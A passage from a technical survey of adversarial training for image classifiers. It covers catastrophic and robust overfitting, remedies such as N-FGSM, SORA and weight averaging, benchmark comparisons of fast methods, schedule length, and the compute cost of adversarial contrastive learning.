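Wong and colleagues blamed the collapse on a lack of variety in the training examples. A single full step from the clean image changes nearly every pixel by exactly the budget, up or down, so the network can learn to resist those two values and nothing in between. PGD attacks on their collapsed networks found perturbations in which most pixel changes were in between. Teymourian and colleagues, who call this epsilon overfitting, found the same pattern by attacking a collapsed network with FGSM perturbations of different sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 and fell sharply at 2/255, although a smaller change should be easier to resist.

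A related explanation concerns the shape of the loss. One step along the gradient's sign finds the worst case exactly if the loss is linear in the pixels, but approximates it poorly if the loss is strongly curved. After a collapse, the gradients at neighbouring points are no longer aligned, and the loss has a sharp peak along the FGSM direction that a full step jumps over. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion, who reported this misalignment in 2020, suggested that a random start helps mainly by making perturbations smaller on average, which keeps the loss nearly linear across them.

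de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, produced evidence against that last point. Their method, N-FGSM, uses larger perturbations than FGSM-RS and collapses less often. Curvature still seems to matter, since the loss surface of their networks stayed smooth, but small perturbations can't be the reason.

Pan studied the weights, keeping a running average of them during training. The averaged weights had 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The gradient of the loss therefore does almost nothing to push the weights back once they drift in that direction, which explains why a collapsed run doesn't recover. This result explains less about why the weights start to drift that way, and Pan acknowledges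 that in plain FGSM training the drift is biased and eventually moves the average too.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted pattern instead of the picture. On this view, the FGSM perturbation acts as the planted pattern. The perturbation depends on the label, so a network can learn to infer the label from it, which would explain why accuracy on attacked images can exceed accuracy on clean ones.

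The paper tests this on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. In a healthy network, the perturbations for different classes formed separate groups. In a collapsed network, the groups overlapped completely, which the paper interprets as a sign that the gradients now flow through a separate pathway. Adding a training term based on the distance between each perturbation and its class average prevented the collapse, and FGSM-RS then reached 14.76% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 0.00%. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images also restored some robustness, but the collapse returned when single-step training resumed.

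These explanations are mostly compatible, since they describe the same event in the pixels, the loss surface, the weights and the learned features. The backdoor explanation has the narrowest support so far. Similar behaviour doesn't establish a common cause, and a perturbation budget of 16/255 makes collapse much more likely than the budgets normally used.

### Remedies

N-FGSM uses the same two passes as FGSM-RS, but it draws the random start from twice the budget, then takes a step of one budget and does not clip the result. A pixel can therefore end up as far as three budgets from its original value. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, so the attack's limit applies around the noisy image. Clipping around the clean image, as FGSM-RS does, removes part of the attack step and leaves a perturbation closer to plain noise. Zhao (2023) also found that removing the clipping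 helped at 16/255, where ordinary FGSM-RS collapsed within ten epochs.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises misalignment between the gradients at the clean image and at a random point nearby. Training with this penalty is slow because it requires differentiating a gradient. De Jorge and colleagues reported that GradAlign takes three times as much computation as FGSM training, and found that N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign's robustness.

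LIET (2025) removes label information during training. This fits the backdoor explanation, since the network can learn a shortcut if the perturbation reveals the label.

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss. Let $g$ be the pixel gradient at the start of the attack, $p$ its sign, and $g'$ the pixel gradient after a step of size $\alpha$ along $p$. The loss climbs at a rate of $\|g\|_1$ at the start and $p^\top g'$ at the end of the step. If the loss is roughly quadratic, the climb stops at a step of

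$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p^\top g' / \|g\|_1}.$$

A long step is safe when the two rates are nearly equal, because the loss is then almost straight, but it would overshoot the peak when the second rate is much lower. As in free training, the backward pass of the weight update computes $g'$ with no extra work, but too late to help the current batch. SORA therefore averages the ratio over recent batches and applies it to the next one. It replaces $\alpha$ in the numerator with a fixed constant and caps the step size at twice the budget. It then draws a separate step for each pixel between zero and $\alpha^*$.

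Teymourian and colleagues use the cosine similarity between the same two gradients, which they call PertAlign, as a warning sign that takes no extra passes to compute. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

On CIFAR-10, SORA's step size stayed at its maximum for almost all of training, so adjusting it had little effect. A small ResNet trained with SORA scored 43.83% under AutoAttack, about the same as the 43.95% with N-FGSM. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM fell to 1.90% and FGSM-RS to 1.03%, while SORA reached 35.54% with the same settings as on CIFAR-10. PGD-2, which takes one more pass, reached 40.84%, and it also beat SORA on the three other convolutional networks that Teymourian and colleagues trained on PathMNIST.

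Pan's remedy follows from the drift account. After each epoch, it measures PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images and resets the weights to their running average if that accuracy is more than 8 points below its best. The underlying training method is single-step, with a third forward pass for the clean image. Training collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it. As Pan admits, four successes are weak evidence, because they are statistically compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%.

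The choice of threshold also matters. On one run, a limit of 8 points gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%, while a limit of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average had already begun to deteriorate, and the run ended at 7.94%. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, which reached only 38.34% with it.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on these methods use different networks, schedules and tests, so their figures are hard to compare. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented 21 methods in one codebase, including two versions of PGD training. They trained each for 100 epochs with three random seeds, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes, 64 × 64 images). All runs used the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule, a batch size of 128 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, with no extra data.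 From each run, they kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images.

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy and its standard deviation over the three seeds for twelve of the methods. "Averaged" means the final model uses a running average of the weights.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 28,573 s | 4.56 GB |
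| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 s | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 15,309 s | 6.58 GB |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 11,463 s | 4.61 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 s | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 11,200 s | 18.57 GB |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 s | 26.20 ± 0.26% | 18.74 ± 0.11% | 10,000 s | 6.64 GB |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 s | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 35,944 s | 6.76 GB |
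| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 s | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 8,163 s | 4.56 GB |
| Free | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 s | 21.76 ± 0.25% | 13.51 ± 0.12% | 8,293 s | 4.57 GB |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 s | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 28,575 s | 4.47 GB |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 8,129 s | 4.56 GB |
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 s | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 8,109 s | 4.56 GB |
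| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 s | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 18.81 ± 0.21% | 19,270 s | 8.85 GB |

The other nine methods scored between 38.33% and 49.73% on CIFAR-10. FGSM-RS-CS is a version of FGSM-RS that smooths convergence, and FGSM-PGI starts each attack from earlier perturbations. NuAT and ELLE add penalties that keep the network's response smooth around each image.

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods "match or surpass" PGD training with much less computation. That conclusion depends on which PGD result they are compared with. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, but they list PGD with and without averaging separately, and the two results differ by about six points on CIFAR-10. The plain PGD runs also used 0.09 GB less memory, which is expected if they kept no second copy of the weights. LIET's lead over plain PGD therefore probably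 comes largely from averaging.

LIET can fairly be said to "match" PGD with averaging, but not to "surpass" it. PGD leads by 0.50 points of robustness on CIFAR-10 and 0.26 on CIFAR-100. LIET leads by 0.11 on Tiny-ImageNet, less than the spread between PGD's seeds. But LIET takes only 37% of PGD's time on CIFAR-10 and 40% on Tiny-ImageNet, so gaining half a point of robustness with PGD takes about 2.6 times as long.

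Neither Pan and Yao nor the project's own FastAT Benchmark homepage gives the number of PGD steps. PGD took 3.2 to 3.5 times as long as FGSM on the three datasets. Based on the number of passes, seven steps should take 3.4 to 4 times as long and ten steps 4.6 to 5.5. Seven is therefore more likely than ten, unless at least a third of the FGSM run was spent on work that doesn't depend on the attack.

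Results with a known ten-step attack support the same conclusion. In Teymourian and colleagues' experiments, PGD-10 beat the best single-step method by 0.25 to 2.5 points under AutoAttack on both CIFAR datasets and all four convolutional networks.

Pan's method with resets, which appeared seven months after the benchmark and uses its protocol, has a better claim to surpass PGD. It scored 50.45% on CIFAR-10, level with averaged PGD, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet. A run took 1.05 hours, against about 2 for PGD. But Pan chose the strengths of the method's two penalties separately for each dataset, and lists about 30 CIFAR-100 runs at various settings. That search took far more time than a single run saves, so the method saves time only for someone who can reuse those settings.

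The benchmark is more useful for showing which methods are unreliable. ELLE's mean and spread on CIFAR-10 are consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. NuAT is the best of the low-compute methods on CIFAR-10 and the worst on CIFAR-100. The setup also hides some collapses, because it keeps the best checkpoint, which comes from before the collapse. That is why plain FGSM scores 37% here and zero in other studies.

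Some methods with similar accuracy and training time differ widely in memory use. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI needs 18.57 GB and a related method, FGSM-MEP-CS, needs 21.21 GB, while LIET needs 4.61 GB. The first two probably need more because they store perturbations for the whole training set, and one copy for 100,000 Tiny-ImageNet images takes about 4.9 GB at 32-bit precision. GradAlign's drawback is speed, since on Tiny-ImageNet it took longer than the PGD training it is supposed to replace.

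### Choosing a method and checking for collapse

For CIFAR-10 or similar images when compute is limited, LIET has the best record across the benchmark's three datasets. N-FGSM is simpler, requiring only a few changed lines in an FGSM training loop. It scores one or two points lower than LIET but takes a quarter less time. FGSM-RS is hard to recommend now. Teymourian and colleagues obtained 42.48% with it on one 18-layer network, but averaged only 14.15% on a near-identical one because training collapsed on some seeds.

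PGD-2 is the safer attack to start with on an unfamiliar dataset. It takes three passes instead of two, but none of the runs that Teymourian and colleagues report with it collapsed. A two-pass method can also end up needing more computation, because failed runs have to be repeated. If it collapses with probability $p$ and each failed run goes to the end, a usable model takes $2/(1-p)$ passes per image on average, which is more than three once $p$ exceeds one third.

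Seven or ten attack steps make sense when robustness matters more than training time, or when a trial run shows that a cheaper attack gives much lower robustness. The gap may be half a point on CIFAR-10, but on PathMNIST, PGD-10 beat SORA by 15 points under AutoAttack.

Any single-step run needs a multi-step check while it is under way:

1. After every epoch, measure accuracy under both FGSM and PGD-10 on images held out from training. Use steps of about 2/255, so that the attack can cross the whole budget.
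2. Stop if PGD-10 accuracy drops sharply while FGSM accuracy holds or rises, and go back to the last good checkpoint. In Pan's healthy runs the figure never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, and the first bad epoch of a collapse brought a drop of at least 9.6.
3. Test the final model with AutoAttack.

The PGD-10 check on 1,000 held-out images takes 10,000 passes, about a tenth of a single-step epoch on CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues used even less compute by running PGD-5 on a single training batch. With this check, the run that started from the clean image kept 38.86% robust accuracy instead of 0.00%.

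The final test matters because the check during training can miss a collapse. One of Pan's runs without the reset scored 59.2% under PGD-10 on its held-out images at the end of training, but 7.57% under AutoAttack on the test set. Its clean accuracy was 92.6%, about 12 points higher than in the runs that didn't collapse. Such a jump is also a reason to suspect that the network has stopped learning from the attack.

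## Choosing the length of a supervised schedule

On CIFAR-10, each epoch of PGD-10 training takes 550,000 passes, so halving the number of epochs saves as much computation as cutting the attack from ten steps to four or five. Extra epochs of adversarial training can also make the network less robust, whereas in standard training they at worst waste computation, because test accuracy usually levels off. The best schedule for adversarial training is therefore often much shorter than the usual 200 epochs.

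### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks for 200 epochs against PGD-10. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of 10 at epochs 100 and 150. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of a wide ResNet jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first drop. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of the run, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

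They found the same decline on every dataset they tried and named it robust overfitting. In the table, "best" is the checkpoint that was most robust on the test set, and "final" is the average of the last five epochs.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final | Clean accuracy, best | Clean accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
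| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

(Clean accuracy comes from the same checkpoints. The ImageNet run continued the training of an already robust network, and its robust accuracy varied by about nine points over the last five epochs.)

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so neither clean accuracy nor the training loss reveals the drop. This robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the training attack but not a stronger one. In robust overfitting, the network becomes weaker against the training attack itself, but only on images it has not seen.

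Robust overfitting also distorts comparisons between methods. TRADES seemed clearly better than plain PGD training partly because its published code stopped training one epoch after the learning rate fell. It reached 56.6% robust accuracy under its own PGD-20 test. When Rice and colleagues also kept the best checkpoint from plain PGD training, that checkpoint scored 57.7% on the same test. With early stopping for both methods and a test about as strong as AutoAttack, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) still puts TRADES ahead, but only by about one point (51.91% against 50.80%).

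### Why robustness falls while the training loss improves

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) attributes the decline to the loss of features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help a network tell cars and trucks from animals, but a wheel in a picture of a car also raises the score for "truck", which the training loss penalises. Early in training the loss is high, and shared features help lower it. Later, the network can lower it further only by relying on features that belong to a single class, such as the shape of a car's roof. This reduces the loss on the training images, but the network needs both kinds of feature to classify new images under attack.

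To measure this, they recorded how much each feature contributed to the correct class's score on attacked test images, and averaged the contributions within each class. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of classes and added up the positive values. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the total rose and fell with robust accuracy.

| Checkpoint | Shared-feature score | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
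|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Epoch 108 (best) | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Epoch 200 | 9.0 | 42.5% |

Networks trained with a budget of only 2/255 showed little robust overfitting and lost almost none of their shared features. The same was true of networks trained on another network's graded predictions, which can label a car as partly truck-like. Wei and colleagues also analysed a simple three-class linear model. Above a certain budget, minimising the robust loss sets the weight on shared features to zero, even though a positive weight would make the correct answer more likely under attack.

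This is good evidence that the two declines occur together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives memorised noise a larger role. It examines test images on which the network resisted attacks at its best checkpoint but not at its last. At the last checkpoint, the network still classified the unaltered images correctly, but much smaller changes could fool it. A network that memorises its training images could plausibly show both effects, and Wei and colleagues also include memorisation in their account.

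### Number of epochs and the learning-rate drop

Researchers have never agreed on a schedule length. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) list the settings of 21 earlier papers, whose runs last from 30 to 300 epochs. For their own experiments they chose 110 epochs, dropping the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105. Both this schedule and the 200-epoch one are still in use. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses 110 epochs in some experiments to save time and 200 in others to match the setting of competing methods.

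With PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, 200 epochs take 110 million passes and 110 epochs take 60.5 million. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that 200 epochs on a machine with four Titan XP cards take about 6 hours for a ResNet-18 and a full day for a wide ResNet. At the same speed, training for 110 epochs instead would save nearly 3 hours for the ResNet-18 and nearly 11 for the wide ResNet.

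The timing of the first drop largely determines how long a run needs to be, because robust accuracy peaks soon afterwards. Rice and colleagues moved the drop in a ResNet-18 run and recorded the best robust accuracy under PGD-10:

| Epoch of the drop | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best robust accuracy | 52.6% | 52.7% | 53.1% | 52.7% | 53.3% |

A run that drops the learning rate at epoch 60 and stops five epochs later takes about 36 million passes, against 58 million for one that drops it at epoch 100 and stops at 105. The shorter run uses 38% less computation but scores about 0.7 points lower. The scores don't rise steadily, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably noise.

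The size of the drop had a larger effect. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.006 gave 54.0%, while lowering it only to 0.05 gave 50.7%. Schedules that lowered the rate gradually, either linearly or along a cosine curve, reached lower peaks than the sudden drop and still overfitted.

### Held-out images and early stopping

Using the test set to choose the best checkpoint overstates the result, because the test images are then no longer unseen. Rice and colleagues instead set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. That checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test set, almost as high as the 53.3% of the checkpoint chosen on the test set.

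Attacking these images with PGD-10 adds less than 2% to the computation in a PGD-10 training epoch. A PGD-40 check on 1,024 images, as in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, adds about 41,000 passes, or 7%. The stronger check is worth running for an unfamiliar loss function, because a weak attack could lead to choosing the wrong checkpoint. In that paper, a network trained with a loss called MART scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but only 60.63% under the stronger final test.

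Keeping the best checkpoint of a full-length run protects robustness but saves no computation. Stopping at epoch 110 instead of 200 avoids 49.5 million passes, but it is hard to know when robust accuracy has peaked. Rice and colleagues saw the peak shortly after the first learning-rate drop, but in the wide ResNet runs of *Uncovering the Limits* it came shortly after the second, at epoch 150, so stopping at epoch 110 would have missed it. Placing the second drop soon after the first, as Pang and colleagues do, avoids most of this problem. The run can then stop once held-out robust accuracy has fallen for several checks in a row.

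### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network whose weights $\theta'$ follow the trained weights $\theta$ slowly. After each update,

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta,$$

and the averaged copy becomes the final model. A decay rate $\tau$ of 0.9975 averages over roughly the last 400 updates, about one epoch of CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128.

For a wide ResNet with PGD-10, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports 50.80% robust accuracy without weight averaging and 52.31% with averaging at $\tau = 0.9975$. Averaging over only about 20 updates gave 50.46%, no better than not averaging. The averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less. The gain from averaging depends on the rest of the training recipe. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the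 PGD results with and without averaging differ by six points.

Averaging needs memory for a second set of weights but no extra passes. Testing both sets of weights on the held-out images takes twice the computation of testing one. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using stored statistics, may also need new statistics for the averaged weights. Pan recomputed them before each test and found that the averaged weights' advantage disappeared without this step. Recomputing them takes only forward runs on some training images.

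*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) proposes that averaging works better once something else has reduced robust overfitting. This is plausible, since an average of steadily worsening networks is unlikely to be good. But the evidence is mixed. In *Uncovering the Limits*, averaging gained only 0.73 points with extra training images and about twice as much without them, even though the extra images reduce overfitting.

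### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each update. It takes no extra passes, but a poor setting can cost more robustness than a change of training method would gain. Pang and colleagues trained a wide ResNet for 110 epochs with three common values:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
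| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |

Clean accuracy barely changed, so tuning on clean images would not reveal the effect. With less weight decay, the network learned faster at first but overfit sooner. Lowering the learning rate before overfitting began did not close the gap.

A low weight decay doesn't always hurt this much. In *Uncovering the Limits*, a slightly smaller wide ResNet scored only 0.08 points lower at 0.0001 than at 0.0005. It lost five points with no weight decay and three at 0.005. Since 0.0005 did well in both sets of experiments, it is a sensible default on CIFAR-10. Trying three values at 110 epochs each would take about 180 million passes, more than most other changes to the schedule could save.

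Weight decay does not replace early stopping. When Rice and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, the best checkpoint reached 53.6% robust accuracy, about the same as with the usual setting, but robust accuracy still fell below 49% by the end of training.

### Very short cyclic runs

Wong and colleagues shortened training to as few as 10 or 15 epochs with a cyclic learning rate. The rate rises linearly from zero to a maximum during the first half of the run, then falls linearly to zero during the second. They set the maximum as high as they could without making the training loss diverge, which was 0.2 for FGSM-RS and PGD-7. The high rate lets the weights move a long way in a few epochs, and the fall lets them settle. In a long stepwise schedule, the weights start to settle only after the first drop in the rate, often at epoch 100.

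Mixed precision does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which made each epoch faster but requires hardware that handles such numbers quickly. Wong and colleagues timed its effect separately in the ImageNet runs, where it cut FGSM-RS training from 14.6 to 12.1 hours and free training from 52.2 to 38.8 hours.

Their target of 45% robust accuracy, which matched the original PGD-7 network, was easier to reach than it seemed. That network had trained for about 200 epochs without early stopping, so its robust accuracy had probably peaked and begun to fall long before training ended.

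Pang and colleagues compared a very short run with a much longer one on the same wide ResNet. Training with FGSM-RS for 15 epochs on a cyclic schedule gave 44.06% accuracy under AutoAttack, while training with PGD-10 for 110 epochs gave 52.19%. The short run used 30 passes per image instead of 1,210, a saving of 97.5%, but its robust accuracy was about eight points lower. Because both the attack and the schedule changed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from training for fewer epochs.

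### Short and long runs with the same attack

The most direct comparisons of schedule length still date from 2020. The first two rows below come from Wong and colleagues, and the others from Rice and colleagues. All are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training attack | Shorter run | Robust accuracy | Longer run | Robust accuracy | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 10 epochs, 80 passes per image | 45% | 40 epochs, 320 passes | 50.69% | PGD-50, 10 restarts |
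| FGSM-RS | 15 epochs, 30 passes | 45% | 30 epochs, 60 passes | 46.06% | PGD-50, 10 restarts |
| FGSM-RS | 50 epochs, 100 passes | 46.8% | 200 epochs, 400 passes | 46.3% best, 40.2% final | PGD-10 |
| PGD-10 | Drop at epoch 60 | 52.6% best | Drop at epoch 100 | 53.3% best | PGD-10 |

PGD training improves a lot between 10 and 40 epochs and much less between 60 and 100. Single-step training levels off earlier. A 50-epoch single-step run with a cyclic schedule was as robust at the end as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run, and it took a quarter of the passes and no checkpoint selection. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the long run used a stepwise schedule and a smaller attack step to avoid catastrophic overfitting.

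A cyclic schedule can also be too long. When Rice and colleagues extended one to 300 epochs, both the best and the final checkpoint got worse.

An early checkpoint from a long run is a poor guide to what a short run can achieve. The 200-epoch run of Wei and colleagues had 36.9% robust accuracy at epoch 10, while the complete ten-epoch run in the table reached 45%. The two runs may differ in their tests and training attacks, but much of the gap probably comes from the learning rate, which was still at its highest at epoch 10 of the longer run.

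### More epochs or more attack steps

With a fixed number of passes, each extra attack step reduces the number of epochs. *Uncovering the Limits* varied the number of steps in 200-epoch runs of a wide ResNet and kept the checkpoint that performed best on held-out images. The last column shows how many epochs each attack would allow on a budget of 1,000 passes per image, or 50 million passes on CIFAR-10.

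| Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Passes per image, 200 epochs | Epochs for 1,000 passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 600 | 333 |
| PGD-4 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 1,000 | 200 |
| PGD-8 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 1,800 | 111 |
| PGD-10 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 2,200 | 91 |
| PGD-16 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 3,400 | 59 |

With a budget of 1,000 passes, PGD-4 can run for the full 200 epochs and reaches 47.91%. PGD-10 can run for only 91 epochs, so its learning rate has to drop at around epoch 80. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, dropping the rate at epoch 80 or 90 instead of 100 lowered the peak by 0.2 to 0.6 points. If the same holds here, PGD-10 would reach a little over 50%, about two points more than PGD-4.

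This estimate combines results from two networks, but other evidence supports it. Pang and colleagues got 52.19% from 110 epochs of PGD-10, while a wide ResNet of the same size in *Uncovering the Limits* got 51.18% from 200 epochs, so the shorter schedule doesn't seem to lose much accuracy. Counting each attack step as a full pass also slightly favours PGD-4. Bartoldson and colleagues count a step as two thirds of a pass, which would let PGD-10 run for 96 epochs instead of 91. PGD-4's clean accuracy, however, was about three points higher.

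With a very small budget, more epochs help more than extra attack steps. In the table of short and long runs, FGSM-RS with 60 passes per image beats PGD-7 with 80, but PGD-7 is well ahead at 320. Free training, which makes eight times as many weight updates as PGD-7 for the same number of passes, only matches it at 80. On a small ResNet, extra attack steps therefore become worthwhile somewhere between 80 and 320 passes per image.

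The attack can also change during the run. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) tests an attack that skips much of its computation in the early epochs and progressively less over a 200-epoch run. Robust accuracy lagged behind ordinary PGD training at first but caught up as the attack became more exact. This suggests that reducing the attack's computation does the least harm early in training.

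Friendly adversarial training, which halts some attacks early, had a clearer drawback. Pang and colleagues found that it raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by three to four points but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to about 46%. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell by less than one point, so testing with that weaker attack alone would have missed most of the loss.

### When a longer run pays

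A longer run is easiest to justify when the training data is more varied. *Uncovering the Limits* added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, used an ordinary classifier to label them, and trained on as many images as 400 epochs of CIFAR-10 contain. That took twice as many passes as the standard run and raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%. Most of the gain came from the new images, since extra epochs on CIFAR-10 alone tend to reduce robustness. Rice and colleagues also added unlabelled images and saw no severe overfitting, but robust accuracy varied by almost ten points between epochs late in the run. The best checkpoint reached 59.8% and the final epochs averaged 52.9%, so it is still necessary to check robust accuracy on held-out data.

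Stronger regularisation mostly makes a long run less harmful. The final network was 2.1 points below its best checkpoint with cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and 2.8 points below with mixup, which blends pairs of images. Neither method made the best checkpoint more than half a point better than early stopping alone.

Changing the network's activation function, the simple operation applied between layers, looks more promising. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* replaces the usual ReLU with the smoother SiLU. In a 200-epoch run, the robust test loss stayed low to the end and was lower than at the best ReLU checkpoint. But a lower loss does not guarantee a similar gain in accuracy. In *Uncovering the Limits*, SiLU raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points.

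Doubling the width of a wide ResNet roughly quadruples the computation in each pass. When Rice and colleagues did this, the network's best robust accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.2%, but it still fell by seven points by the end of the 200 epochs. Spare computation is therefore better used for a larger network than for extra epochs on a small one, but the larger network also needs early stopping.

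## What contrastive training with multi-step attacks costs

On CIFAR-10, supervised adversarial training usually reaches its best robustness within 200 epochs. Contrastive methods that attack their training images with PGD usually run for 1,000. Each of their epochs also takes longer, because every image goes through the network as several views. A typical run therefore takes eight or nine times as long as a supervised one. Most of the increase comes from the additional epochs. The extra views and the attacks on them account for a factor of about two.

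### How RoCL, ACL and AdvCL work

RoCL, ACL and AdvCL all build on SimCLR. They make two augmented views of an image, $a$ and $b$, and use PGD with a budget of 8/255 to find perturbations that raise the contrastive loss. They differ in what they attack and which views they pull together. In the formulas below, a tilde marks an attacked view.

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced RoCL (robust contrastive learning), which attacks one view for seven steps. The update then treats both the other view and the attacked copy as partners of the clean view:

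$$\ell(a;\,b,\tilde a) + \lambda\,\ell(\tilde a;\,b)$$

Here $\ell(a;\,b,\tilde a)$ is SimCLR's loss for view $a$ with two partners instead of one. The extra term pulls the attacked copy towards $b$, but its weight $\lambda$ is only 1/256.

ACL, the method of Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, attacks both views. Each of its five attack steps moves the two views so as to push them apart. The update adds SimCLR's loss on the clean pair to the same loss on the attacked pair:

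$$\ell(a,b) + \ell(\tilde a,\tilde b)$$

Clean and attacked views share all the convolution weights but have separate batch normalisation. Jiang and colleagues froze the encoder, trained a linear classifier on clean images and tested the network with each type of batch normalisation. It scored 79.76% on clean images and 30.31% under PGD with the normalisation for attacked views, compared with 91.02% and 0.20% with the normalisation for clean views.

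In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) objected to attacking augmented views because such a view may show only a small part of an image, whereas a robustness test attacks the whole image. Their method, AdvCL, therefore attacks the original image $x$ for five steps and contrasts the attacked image with the two clean views. A fourth view, $x_h$, keeps only the fine detail of the image.

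AdvCL also borrows something from supervised training. Before the run, an encoder trained on ImageNet sorts the images into clusters, and each image's cluster $c$ serves as a pseudo-label. Another attack then looks for a perturbation that raises the classification loss $L$ on that pseudo-label. The full loss is

$$\ell(a,\,b,\,\tilde x,\,x_h) + 0.2\,L(\tilde x',\,c)$$

where $\ell$ now covers all pairs of the four views, and $\tilde x'$ is the image attacked through its pseudo-label.

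### Counting the passes

Each ACL attack step takes two forward-backward passes through the network, one for each view of the image, so five steps take ten. The weight update takes four more, one for each of the two clean and two attacked views. ACL therefore takes 14 passes per image in every epoch, compared with 11 for supervised PGD-10 and two for SimCLR.

| Method | Attack | Views in the update | Passes per image | If an attack step costs two thirds of a pass |
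|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Supervised PGD-5 | 1 image, 5 steps | 1 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Supervised PGD-10 | 1 image, 10 steps | 1 | 11 | 7.7 |
| RoCL | 1 view, 7 steps | 3 | 10 | 7.7 |
| ACL | 2 views, 5 steps | 4 | 14 | 10.7 |
| AdvCL | 1 image, 5 steps for each of two losses | 5 | 15 | 11.7 |

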